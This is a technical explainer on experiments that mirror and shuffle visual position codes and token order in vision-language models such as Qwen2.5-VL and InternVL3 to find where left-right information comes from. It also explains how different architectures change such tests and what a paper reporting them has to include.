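Random permutations of the columns give a cleaner comparison. A random permutation reverses the order of any two objects in different columns half the time. Cui and colleagues located both objects in 57 to 63 per cent of the geometry-consistent items and split the results by whether the permutation had reversed their order. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed. The second row is the sum of the third row and the reported differences.

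| Permutation of the encoder's columns | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-4B | InternVL3-2B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | 96.3 | 93.6 | 87.1 | 83.8 |
| Random, reverses the two objects | 62.2 | 44.6 | 69.6 | 61.0 |
| Random, keeps their order | 31.2 | 16.6 | 43.5 | 42.1 |

Reversing the objects changed more answers than keeping their order, by 18.9 to 31.0 percentage points, so direction matters in all four models. If only direction mattered, the last row, where the objects keep their order, would be close to zero. In one model, 43.5 per cent of answers changed in that condition, so the scrambled code often disrupts its answers regardless of direction.

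On What'sUp, when random permutations changed the Qwen models' answers, only 3 to 39 per cent of the changed answers moved to the opposite side. The share was mostly below the one in three expected from a random choice among the other options. One possible explanation is that a scrambled code breaks up the objects, while a mirror or a shift keeps most neighbouring patches together. In InternVL3-2B the share was higher, at 40 to 84 per cent.

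The encoder mirror's 84.3 to 93.2 per cent agreement therefore reflects both a real effect of direction and an unknown amount of disruption. The four-option results and the boxes are better evidence of direction than the agreement rate.

### ID-only mirrors

Cui and colleagues reversed the visual tokens' width IDs in the language model. This changed at most 2.8 per cent of geometry-consistent left-right answers in any model, option order or tiling they tested.

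In Qwen2.5-VL, however, this edit barely changes the attention computation, because M-RoPE assigns the slowest rotations to width. The fastest width pair turns by only $1.78 \times 10^{-4}$ radians per position. The model uses a RoPE constant of one million, which makes the pair even slower than it would be with the usual constant of 10,000.

In an image 36 visual tokens wide, the mirror moves an ID by at most 35 positions, and the largest change to a token's rotation is

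$$35 \times 1.78 \times 10^{-4} \approx 0.0062 \text{ radians},$$

or about a third of a degree. The change between two visual tokens can be twice that, because an offset of 35 becomes −35, but this is still less than one degree. A model could depend on its width rotations and show almost no effect from this edit.

InternVL3 is a better test because its language model uses plain RoPE, so mirroring the position IDs affects both the fast-rotating and slow-rotating pairs of dimensions. Reversing the IDs within each row of a 16 by 16 grid moves them by up to 15 positions and changes the rotations by 0.32 radians on average, more than fifty times the maximum change in Qwen2.5-VL. This still changed only 2.5 per cent of the answers in InternVL3-2B and 1.2 per cent in the 8B version.

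InternVL3's training used varying steps between visual token IDs, which might have made the model insensitive to them. Qwen3-VL-4B, whose interleaved axes give the width IDs both fast and slow rotations, is a useful check. Mirroring only the IDs changed 2.0 per cent of its answers on CV-Bench and 1.5 per cent on What'sUp.

### Order-only mirrors

The language model could also get left and right from the causal order, since a token normally comes after the tokens to its left in the same row. The order-only mirror reverses that order within each row.

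This changed 2.3 per cent of all left-right answers in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 2.9 per cent in the 7B model. It changed 2.0 per cent of the geometry-consistent answers in InternVL3-2B and 0.3 per cent (one of 344) in Qwen3-VL-4B. It changed none of Qwen3-VL-4B's 203 answers on What'sUp.

A left-right mirror reverses the order of only 4 per cent of the token pairs in a 24 by 24 grid, but larger changes to the order also had little effect. Reading the grid column by column instead of row by row reverses 46 per cent of the pairs, and it changed 3.1 to 3.9 per cent of the left-right answers in Qwen2.5-VL. Reversing the order of the rows changed 3.7 to 4.4 per cent. Neither edit swaps left and right, yet the mirror had no more effect than they did, so there is no sign that the few answers it changed were due to the swap in direction.

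Mirroring order and IDs together changed 2.3 per cent of the answers in both Qwen2.5-VL models, which suggests that the tokens' slots don't have a large effect on left-right answers. The encoder mirror's close agreement with the real flip also supports this, because the flip puts the tokens into mirrored slots and the encoder mirror leaves the slots unchanged.

### Removing the encoder's width code

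These results apply to language models that still receive the encoder's layout information in every embedding. Cui and colleagues therefore removed the encoder's width code and retested the language model's position signals.

In Qwen2.5-VL they gave every patch the same width ID, repeating an ablation by Zhang and colleagues. In InternVL3-2B they averaged the position vectors across each row. Left-right accuracy fell to between 48.0 and 50.1 per cent, about chance, while up-down accuracy changed by at most 5.6 points, so the models could still recognise the objects well enough to relate them vertically. The intact token order and width IDs didn't make up for the missing column information.

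Cui, Prakash and colleagues had found more of a backup in the language model when they removed the objects' order from the embeddings of simple images. Both results can be right, because the two studies used different tasks and replacements.

After the removal, only 47 geometry-consistent items remained for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 44 for InternVL3-2B. Qwen2.5-VL-3B had three, because it now answered "left" 99.2 per cent of the time. On the remaining items, the language model edits had more effect than before.

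| Mirror applied after the removal | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 47 items | InternVL3-2B, 44 items |
|---|---|---|
| IDs only | 6.4% | 20.5% |
| Order only | 25.5% | 29.5% |
| Order and IDs | 29.8% | 29.5% |

The last row represents 14 answers in one model and 13 in the other, and the 95 per cent intervals run from about 18 to 44 per cent. Cui and colleagues say they can't rule out a weak contribution from the language model. InternVL3-2B's response to the ID-only mirror also suggests that training left it with some sensitivity to the IDs.

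These changes may be weak evidence about direction. A model that is right half the time on both the original and the flipped images must get about as many questions wrong on both as right on both. The few items left may be ones where two nearly random answers happened to be correct. Such answers could change after almost any edit, so mirroring the rows on the same items would be a useful check.

The removal test shows only that these trained models hardly use token order to tell left from right. A language model trained without this code might still learn to do so.

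### Two separately encoded tiles

Token order does seem to matter when the encoder can't supply the layout. Cui and colleagues cut each image into a left and a right tile and had InternVL3-2B encode them separately. The encoder code then shows where a patch is within its tile but not which tile is on the left. Only the language model's slots and IDs contain that information.

Splitting the images lowered left-right accuracy from 73.1 to 66.7 per cent, and swapping the two tiles lowered it further to 63.0 per cent. These percentages fit a set of 108 questions, so the swap lost a net four correct answers. Cui and colleagues also measured the log-odds of the correct answer, which are more sensitive than accuracy. The log-odds fell by 0.643 (95 per cent interval 0.395 to 0.901), which roughly halves the odds.

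The effect disappears in InternVL3's default setting, which adds a small copy of the whole image. There, the ID-only and order-only mirrors, which also reversed the tile columns, each changed 2.8 per cent of the answers. Mirroring the encoder's position code within each tile and within the small copy changed 86.2 per cent. The small copy's encoder position code covers the whole layout, so the model may no longer need to infer which tile comes first.

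### The last global-attention block

The encoder applies rotary codes again in every layer, or block, so an experimenter can mirror them in only some blocks. Qwen2.5-VL's encoder has 32 blocks. In 28 of them, a patch attends only to patches in the same small window. In the other four (blocks 7, 15, 23 and 31, counting from 0), every patch attends to the whole image. These are the results for the geometry-consistent left-right items of the 7B model.

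| Blocks with a mirrored width code | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| All 32 | 95.4% |
| The four global blocks | 95.4% |
| The last global block alone | 72.5% |
| The first three global blocks | 18.7% |
| The 28 windowed blocks | 6.7% |

The windowed blocks' small contribution isn't surprising, because two objects in different windows can't exchange information there. The size of the last block's effect is more surprising. Changing the rotations in that block alone reversed most of the answers, even though the patches had already passed through 31 blocks with the correct codes, including three with global attention.

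In the 3B model, mirroring only the last block changed 86.6 per cent of the answers, compared with 83.3 per cent for mirroring all blocks. Over all left-right questions, mirroring the last block changed 111 answers from "right" to "left" and 69 the other way. Mirroring every block except the last changed 69 answers to "left" and one to "right", so mirroring the earlier blocks seems mostly to push this model towards "left", the answer it gives more often.

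The results show which rotations affect the output, but not where the model first represents left and right. For example, earlier blocks could find and group the objects before the last block relates them to each other.

### Up and down

Answers about up and down depend less consistently on the encoder code. The height mirror changed 45.5 to 69.8 per cent of geometry-consistent answers on CV-Bench, and 77.9 to 83.8 per cent on What'sUp. Random answers would give a rate near one half with two options, so Cui and colleagues compared the mirror with other permutations of the rows. On CV-Bench, the mirror's rate was about 20 percentage points higher than that of the most disruptive alternative in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and 27 points higher in InternVL3-2B. The 10-point margin in Qwen2.5-VL-3B could be due to chance.

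Token order also has more effect on these answers. Reversing the order of the rows changed 16.9 per cent of all up-down answers in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 18.7 per cent in the 7B model. To test whether this came from direction, Cui and colleagues used two controls they describe as "of the same strength". The table compares them on geometry-consistent items, and its last column gives the share of token pairs whose causal order each edit would reverse in a 24 by 24 grid.

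| Order-only edit to the rows | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | 23.9% | 20.8% | 96% |
| Shift by half the height | 15.9% | 11.6% | 50% |
| Random order | 12.5% | 11.2% | 48% |

Counted this way, the controls are only about half as strong as the mirror, and they changed roughly half to two thirds as many answers. Disruption alone could produce this pattern, so the mirror's larger effect is little evidence that the model uses the row order to tell up from down. Cui and colleagues don't claim that it does.

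The content inside the patches may provide another clue. Flipping an image vertically changes how the contact between a cup and the table beneath it looks, while a left-right flip leaves it much the same. Cui and colleagues flipped images vertically and restored the patches' original height positions. On What'sUp, this moved the answer away from the flipped-image answer on 36.4 to 64.6 per cent of the up-down questions. The horizontal version did so on 91.7 to 97.6 per cent of the left-right questions.

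Many up-down answers had not changed even when the image itself was flipped vertically. Among items that the models answered correctly in both orientations, 60.6 per cent of up-down answers and 66.2 per cent of left-right answers returned to the original in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The difference was clear only in InternVL3-2B, where the shares were 66.2 and 91.3 per cent. What'sUp's up-down questions also involve contact ("on" and "under"), while its left-right questions involve separate objects, so the difference may have nothing to do with the vertical axis.

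The encoder's height code also affects judgements of depth, since objects higher in a picture are often farther away. Mirroring the height code changed 43.9 per cent of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers about which object was closer, while mirroring the width code changed 19.7 per cent. Random changes to the height code changed fewer answers than the mirror did, but pushed them just as consistently away from the rule that higher objects are farther. The model needs an intact height code to use this rule, but the test doesn't show that mirroring the code reverses the rule.

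### Mirrors compared with random shuffles

Cui and colleagues discuss why mirroring only the token order or only the position IDs has so little effect when some random shuffles have a large one. In *Beyond Semantics*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that shuffling barely affected LLaVA-1.5 on CV-Bench. But Cui and colleagues also cite a result in which the model's performance dropped sharply on synthetic images, where it can't use familiar combinations of objects as a shortcut.

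They suggest several explanations, including differences between the models and the tasks. Shortcuts in the benchmarks can't be the whole explanation, because the ID-only mirror changed at most 1.5 per cent of the answers even on What'sUp's controlled photographs. They also note that randomly shuffling all the tokens is more disruptive than mirroring them along one axis.

Mirroring a row keeps neighbouring tokens next to each other, whereas a random shuffle scatters them. A model's performance could therefore depend on related tokens staying together but not on the direction of each row, and only the shuffle would reveal that dependence.

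The same distinction may explain why the IDs can matter for other tasks. The IVC-Prune paper, which Cui and colleagues discuss, presents a method for discarding visual tokens and describes the language model's position IDs as "implicit visual coordinates" that spatial reasoning depends on. The IDs could help a model find or select tokens without deciding whether the answer is "left" or "right". Mirroring also can't substitute for reordering video frames, because the position code within a single image contains no information about time.

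### Errors that remain

A model can get left and right wrong even when its encoder's position code works. When Cui and colleagues swapped the two objects in a question, 64 to 93 per cent of the wrong answers still gave the same relation. The model may have failed to connect the relation to the right object, or to find one of the objects.

Some training improves how the language model handles this information. SpatialLadder, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B with extra spatial training, scored 8.0 points higher than the original model on CV-Bench's spatial questions. Combining the original encoder with SpatialLadder's language model raised the score by 9.2 points over the original, while combining SpatialLadder's encoder with the original language model lowered it by 4.1 points, possibly because the parts were mismatched. The encoder mirror still worked in SpatialLadder, and the ID-only mirror still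 changed none of its left-right answers. So changes to the language model can improve spatial accuracy even when the direction comes from the encoder.

### How far the results reach

All of this comes from one preprint, and no model in it has more than 8 billion parameters. The four-model comparison includes only one clear case of each type of encoder code, plus Qwen3-VL, which combines them. Larger models might make more use of token order. The still-image results don't measure how any of these models would describe a scene in free-form text.

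Cui and colleagues chose several measures after seeing the main results and label these analyses post hoc. The measures include the geometry-consistent subset, the share of What'sUp answers that move to the opposite side, and the split between permutations that keep the objects' order and those that reverse it. The choice of subset matters little for the main contrast, because the encoder mirror also agrees with the flip on most questions in the full set, and the ID-only mirror changed only 0.3 to 0.8 per cent of all left-right answers in Qwen2.5-VL. The split by object order needs independent replication more, because it supplies much of the evidence that CV-Bench answers follow direction.

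The What'sUp intervals are also somewhat too narrow, because the benchmark has several photographs of the same pairs of objects. Rounding sometimes gave both options the same score, and these ties went to the first option. Removing them changed the main rates by a few points at most. The left-right results were also much the same with the options in reverse order. The encoder mirror then changed 91.7 per cent of the geometry-consistent answers in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the ID-only mirror changed 0.6 per cent.

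## How mergers, windows, tiles and encoder-free designs alter the tests

LLaVA-1.5 suits the shuffling tests because its encoder lets every patch attend to every other patch and its projector processes each vector separately. Qwen2.5-VL has neither property, and most other recent models depart from LLaVA's design in some way. With these models, an experimenter has to decide what else must move with a patch or visual token, and a script written for LLaVA may run a different test from the one intended.

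### Projectors that merge neighbouring patches

The projector in Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL turns each group of 2 by 2 encoder outputs into one visual token, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*. It joins the four vectors end to end and passes them through a two-layer network $h$:

$$\mathbf{t} = h\big([\mathbf{f}_{\text{top left}},\ \mathbf{f}_{\text{top right}},\ \mathbf{f}_{\text{bottom left}},\ \mathbf{f}_{\text{bottom right}}]\big).$$

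Each quarter of the input has its own weights, so the same four vectors in a different order give a different token.

Between the encoder and the language model, a shuffle can come before or after the merge. A shuffle after the merge moves whole groups of patches without changing any token. A shuffle of single vectors before the merge puts four unrelated parts of the image into each token. A 448-pixel image in Qwen2.5-VL has 32 by 32 patches, which form 256 groups of four. These groups contain 1,536 pairs of patches, and after a random shuffle of single vectors, on average fewer than five of those pairs still share a group. The language model has probably never received tokens like these, so a loss of accuracy would be weak evidence that it depends on token order.

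Shuffling the image in patch-sized cells also separates the pixels that belong to one visual token. To keep them together, each cell must cover at least the area of one token.

| Model | Side of a patch, in pixels | Patches per visual token | Side of a visual token, in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 14 | 1 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 14 | 4 | 28 |
| InternVL3 | 14 | 4 | 28 |
| Qwen3-VL | 16 | 4 | 32 |
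| Gemma 3 | 14 | 16 | 56 |

InternVL's merging step, called "pixel shuffle" in its code, regroups vectors in a fixed way and does not scramble them. Gemma 3 takes a plain average over each 4 by 4 group, so reordering encoder outputs within a group has no effect.

Some mergers join a strip of patches instead of a square. *MiniGPT4-V2*'s projector groups patches in reading order, as *Window Token Concatenation for Efficient Visual Large Language Models* (2025) describes, so each token covers a strip of a row, and the strip is the unit to move.

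Merging also makes mirroring the patches different from mirroring the visual tokens. Mirroring the patch columns moves each merged group of patches to the other side and swaps the left and right patches inside it, while mirroring the visual tokens only moves the groups. Cui and colleagues reassigned the codes patch by patch in their encoder mirror, but for their random permutations they moved columns of merged tokens, which kept each token's two patch columns together.

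The order of the list can also mislead, because patches aren't always stored row by row. Qwen2.5-VL's software stores them group by group, so if the patches in a grid of two rows and four columns are numbered row by row from 0, patches 0, 1, 4 and 5 come before 2, 3, 6 and 7. Cui and colleagues generated their mirrored position codes before this reordering, which avoided mixing up the two orders.

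### Windowed attention

Qwen2.5-VL's encoder restricts attention to small windows in most of its layers. Hugging Face's documentation page *Qwen2.5-VL* gives speed as the reason. *Unified Pix Token And Word Token Generative Language Model* (2026) gives the maximum window size as 112 by 112 pixels, or 8 by 8 patches. The released model has four layers with full attention. The same paper also reports that the text introducing Qwen2.5-VL mentions four such layers, while the architecture figure shows only one.

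A window is a kind of mask. Let $M$ be a table with 0 where one patch may attend to another and minus infinity elsewhere, and add it to the attention scores before the softmax. If each patch keeps its position code, the earlier proof of equivariance becomes

$$\text{Attn}(PZ,\ PMP^\top) = P\,\text{Attn}(Z, M).$$

The mask has to move with the patches. If it stays where it was, the equality is only guaranteed when $PMP^\top = M$, which means that patches sharing a window before the move still share one afterwards. An experimenter can reorder patches within a window or exchange whole windows of the same size. (Windows at the right and bottom edges may be smaller, because Qwen2.5-VL doesn't pad them.)

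In Qwen2.5-VL, reassigning the codes doesn't fully reproduce a pre-encoder shuffle, because each patch stays in its old window. An encoder mirror differs from a real flip in the same way unless the image is a whole number of windows wide. At those widths, a mirror maps windows onto windows. Cui and colleagues' example image is 36 visual tokens wide, or exactly nine windows, so this difference doesn't arise.

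The code hosted by Hugging Face also reorders the patches itself. It uses a window of 112 pixels, a patch size of 14 and a merge size of 2, so each window holds 4 by 4 visual tokens. It sorts the patches so that each window's patches are consecutive, moves their rotary position embeddings with them, and restores the original order only after the merger has run.

A script that edits the merger's output directly receives the tokens in window order. In a 448-pixel image, each row and each window has 16 visual tokens, so reversing every run of 16 tokens to mirror the rows would instead rotate each window by 180 degrees. A uniformly random shuffle at the same point still gives the right distribution, so the mistake about token order can go unnoticed until someone tries a structured permutation.

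Other efficient forms of attention depend on the order of patches in the list. In *REOrdering Patches Improves Vision Models*, Kutscher, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers from scratch with six patch orders. A plain vision transformer scored about 37.5 per cent on ImageNet in every order. Longformer, whose attention window slides along the list, gained up to 1.83 points over reading order. Transformer-XL, which keeps a memory of earlier segments, lost 6.43 points when the patches followed a spiral. These models were trained with each order, so the results don't predict how much accuracy an already trained model would lose if its patches were reordered. They do show that moving the position codes along with the patches isn't enough to make order irrelevant in such encoders.

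A model's family doesn't reliably indicate its attention pattern. *Qwen-VL* (2023), an ancestor of Qwen2.5-VL, tried window attention and rejected it because training loss was significantly higher. At 448 pixels, windows only cut the time per training step from 10 seconds to 9.

### Resamplers with learned queries

A resampler replaces the grid with a fixed number of outputs. Each output $k$ has a learned query $\mathbf{u}_k$, which attends to all the encoder's outputs $\mathbf{f}_i$:

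$$\mathbf{r}_k = \sum_i \alpha_{ki}\,\mathbf{v}(\mathbf{f}_i), \qquad \alpha_{ki} = \underset{i}{\text{softmax}}\big(\mathbf{u}_k \cdot \mathbf{k}(\mathbf{f}_i)\big).$$

Shuffling the encoder's outputs just before a resampler that sums over them without position codes changes neither the visual tokens nor the answer, because the order of terms in a sum doesn't matter. This result follows from the formula, so it isn't evidence that the model has learned to tolerate shuffling. Some resamplers add a position code to each key according to its place in the list. Shuffling then has an effect, unless the codes move with the keys.

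A resampler's output 5 might summarise the largest object in one picture and the background in another. It therefore has no fixed neighbours on its left or below, and mirroring the tokens left to right has no meaning. The language model has learned only that the output of query 5 arrives in slot 5. Shuffling the outputs breaks that pairing, and a loss of accuracy shows that the model relied on it.

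*Window Token Concatenation* also reports that resamplers lose more information than projectors that join neighbouring vectors, especially for tasks such as locating objects. A model with a resampler may therefore have little spatial accuracy to lose when the tokens are permuted.

A few designs with learned queries keep a grid. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (Du, Nian and colleagues, 2026) describes Granite Vision, an IBM model with several branches built on the Q-Former, a resampler. Those branches output a 12 by 12 grid, so spatial permutations still make sense there. The experimenter therefore has to check what each learned query covers to know whether a spatial permutation makes sense.

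### Tiles, thumbnails and separators

Many models cut a large image into tiles and encode each tile separately. InternVL3 uses up to 12 tiles plus a thumbnail of the whole image. Each takes 256 visual tokens, for a maximum of 3,328.

The encoder and projector process each tile independently, so moving a whole tile's pixels before the encoder produces exactly the same tokens as moving its visual tokens after the projector. Objects inside the tile stay intact, and the embeddings contain no information about where their tile belongs. This is why Cui and colleagues found a rare sign that token order mattered when they swapped two tiles.

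Shuffling tokens within each tile preserves the order of the tiles, and the choice between shuffling before the encoder and after the projector is the same as for a single image. Shuffling tokens across all the tiles removes both the order of the tiles and the order of the tokens within them. Each embedding still encodes its position in its original tile, but in a 12-tile image only about one token in twelve remains in that tile.

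The experimenter has to decide separately whether to shuffle the thumbnail. If only the tiles are shuffled, the model still has a complete, ordered copy of the picture at lower resolution. Shuffling the original image before tiling scrambles the thumbnail too, and more severely. Suppose the tiles form a grid of four columns and three rows, measuring 1,792 by 1,344 pixels. In the 448-pixel thumbnail, a 28-pixel cell shrinks to 7 by about 9 pixels, which is smaller than a patch. Shuffling cells that line up with whole patches in the tiles therefore mixes content within the thumbnail's patches.

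Cui and colleagues avoided these problems in their main InternVL3 runs by resizing every image to a single square tile. This gave each image one clean grid but distorted its proportions.

Models also differ in how they order the tokens from tiles. InternVL3 lists them tile by tile. LLaVA-NeXT's code joins the tiles into one large grid, lists the grid's tokens row by row, and adds a learned separator vector at the end of each row. The same permutation of list positions would therefore rearrange the image differently in the two models.

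Separators should normally stay in place. Suppose a grid of 24 by 24 visual tokens has a separator after every row, which makes 600 vectors. If the shuffle includes the separators, on average only about one of the 24 row ends still has one. The model then loses the markers for row ends as well as the order of the image content. Reading the grid column by column raises a similar problem when the image isn't square, because the new lines have a different length and the separators no longer fall at their ends.

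### Encoder features that enter later layers

Qwen3-VL sends visual information into the language model more than once. It takes features from three intermediate levels of the encoder, passes each through its own merger, and adds the results to the visual tokens' vectors in the first three layers of the language model. The method comes from an earlier model, DeepStack.

Write $T$ for the ordinary visual tokens and $G_1, G_2, G_3$ for the features that arrive later, all in slot order. A proper post-projector shuffle of this model is

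$$(PT,\ PG_1,\ PG_2,\ PG_3).$$

A script that shuffles only the input tokens produces $(PT, G_1, G_2, G_3)$, with the three sets of intermediate features still in their original order. The model may then add features from a patch of carpet to the token for a patch of sky. This corrupts the tokens, and the unshuffled features also preserve much of the image's layout. Cui and colleagues moved the intermediate features with their tokens, so the small order-only effects they found in Qwen3-VL don't come from this mismatch.

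Du and colleagues tested such models with conflicting features by changing the colour of one object in a photograph and feeding the altered version only to the input or only to the later layers. Across 128 such edits, changing the input switched 65 to 74 per cent of the answers about the object in Qwen3-VL-8B and 32B, and changing the later features switched none. In the original DeepStack model, changing the input switched 5 per cent and changing the later features switched 63 per cent. Shuffling only the input tokens in DeepStack would therefore leave the features that determine many of its answers in their original order.

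The later features may still matter in a shuffle despite the Qwen3-VL result, because their influence grew when Du and colleagues made the input worse. In synthetic images of striped shapes, conflicting later features switched 20 per cent of Qwen3-VL-32B's answers when the input image was clear and 81 per cent when it was slightly blurred. Shuffling the input tokens may have a similar effect, although nobody tested that in these experiments.

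Setting the later features to zero would also remove the mismatch. Doing so lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score on questions about object attributes by only 0.3 points. The drop might be larger on spatial questions, so an experimenter would first have to measure accuracy with the later features removed and the tokens in their original order.

### Image tokens that attend in both directions

In Gemma 3, the tokens of an image attend to one another in both directions, while text attention remains causal. As derived earlier, with this attention pattern an order-only edit does not affect the answer, and a post-projector shuffle is equivalent to an ID-only edit. Finding no effect from an order-only edit in Gemma 3 is therefore a check on the code, not evidence about the model.

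The equality does not always hold in this model, because five in every six layers of its language model let a token attend only to about the previous 1,024 slots. With a short question, all 256 visual tokens fall within that range. If a long text follows the image, the range can end partway through the image, and moving tokens between slots then changes which ones the answer can attend to directly in those layers.

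The software may also need a separate list marking the image tokens before it can build the two-way mask. If a shuffling script passes finished embeddings to the language model without that list, the mask can become causal without warning. An order-only edit would reveal this if it changed the outputs by more than rounding error.

Zhang and colleagues note in their work on repeated images that attention within the image may differ by model, so the mask needs to be checked for each one. Diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens over several rounds instead of writing from left to right, are another case. *Intern Lumina U2* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that processes images with context from both directions. The model represents each image position with eight discrete codes and joins their embeddings at the input. A permutation has to move these eight codes together,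 for the same reason that it has to move the four patches in a merged token together.

### Language-model layers without position encoding

Some language models, including Meta's Llama 4, leave out rotary encoding in some of their layers. *VectraYX-Vision-1B* (Santillana, 2026) describes another, built to read cybersecurity screenshots, in which every fourth layer has no position encoding.

Attention in a layer without position IDs depends only on the tokens' contents and the causal mask, so an ID-only edit can act only through the other layers. If the edit has little effect on the answers, the model may be getting the order from the mask in the layers without IDs. An order-only edit tests this possibility because it changes the causal order in every layer.

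Santillana compared three versions of the language model to see whether the missing rotary encoding helps or hurts with images. The version with rotary encoding in every layer read one more of the nine test fields than the others. This doesn't settle the question, because all three versions scored near the minimum and the weights came from a model trained with a different arrangement of layers. Santillana measured that mismatch at 0.135 nats per token on ordinary text.

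### Models without a separate encoder

An encoder-free model feeds patches into the language model after little more than a matrix multiplication. Adept's Fuyu-8B, released in 2023, is a simple example. It multiplies each patch by a learned matrix $B$, adds no position vector of its own, and marks the end of each row with a special token. Shuffling the patches and shuffling the visual tokens are then the same operation:

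$$(PX)B = P(XB).$$

Mono-InternVL adds learned position vectors $C$ to its patches, so shuffling the image is not quite the same as shuffling the finished tokens. Shuffling the image gives $PXB + C$, while shuffling the tokens gives $P(XB + C)$. In the second case, each token keeps the position vector for its original place, so the language model still has information about where the patch came from.

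In either design, the shuffle happens before the patches have exchanged any information. Each embedding contains only its own patch's pixels and, at most, a position vector, so it has no surrounding context from which the model could recover the layout. This removes the main reason a post-projector shuffle understates a model's dependence on layout, but the test now breaks up objects, which is the main weakness of a pre-encoder shuffle.

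In an encoder-free design, the language model also does the vision encoder's work. Its layers have to combine visual tokens into objects, so you would expect position IDs and slots to matter more. Zhang and colleagues' ablations of Mono-InternVL weakly support this.

An experimenter could recover something like the usual comparison by shuffling the visual tokens' vectors after a chosen layer of the language model. These vectors contain little context after the first layer but may contain a lot after the tenth. If the loss shrinks as the shuffle moves deeper, that would suggest the earlier layers had already used the order. A deeper shuffle also disturbs fewer layers, so the experiment would need a control, such as shuffling an equal number of text tokens at each depth.

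### What a paper has to report

Two experiments described as "shuffling the image tokens" of Qwen2.5-VL can differ, and the same script can behave differently after a software update. For example, a correction to the Transformers library changed the time IDs of still images, as shown in SemanticDiff's *Fix Qwen2.5-VL temporal RoPE scaling applied to still images*. The old code multiplied the starting ID by a factor meant for video, so with a factor of 2, an image starting at ID 10 would have had a time ID of 20. Another update, shown in SemanticDiff's *Extract dynamic vision/audio tensors into standalone pure functions*, moved the code for windows and rotary codes into a shared file, where older editing scripts may no longer reach it.

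To repeat a shuffle, a reader needs to know:

- the exact model revision and library version (Cui and colleagues give both, with version 4.57.6 of Transformers)
- the image size after resizing, the patch grid, the number of tiles and whether the model received a thumbnail
- the unit that moved, such as a patch, a merged group, a window or a tile, and the line of code or module where it moved
- what moved with it, including encoder codes, position IDs, window membership and intermediate features, and what happened to separators
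- the attention mask within the image, and whether the text kept its original position IDs
- how the permutation was drawn, with its seeds, the number of draws, and whether every image had the same one
- numerical precision and the rule for ties, since up to 6.1 per cent of the CV-Bench answers in one of Cui and colleagues' models had exactly tied scores
- the result of running the same code with a permutation that moves nothing, which should reproduce the unedited model's outputs
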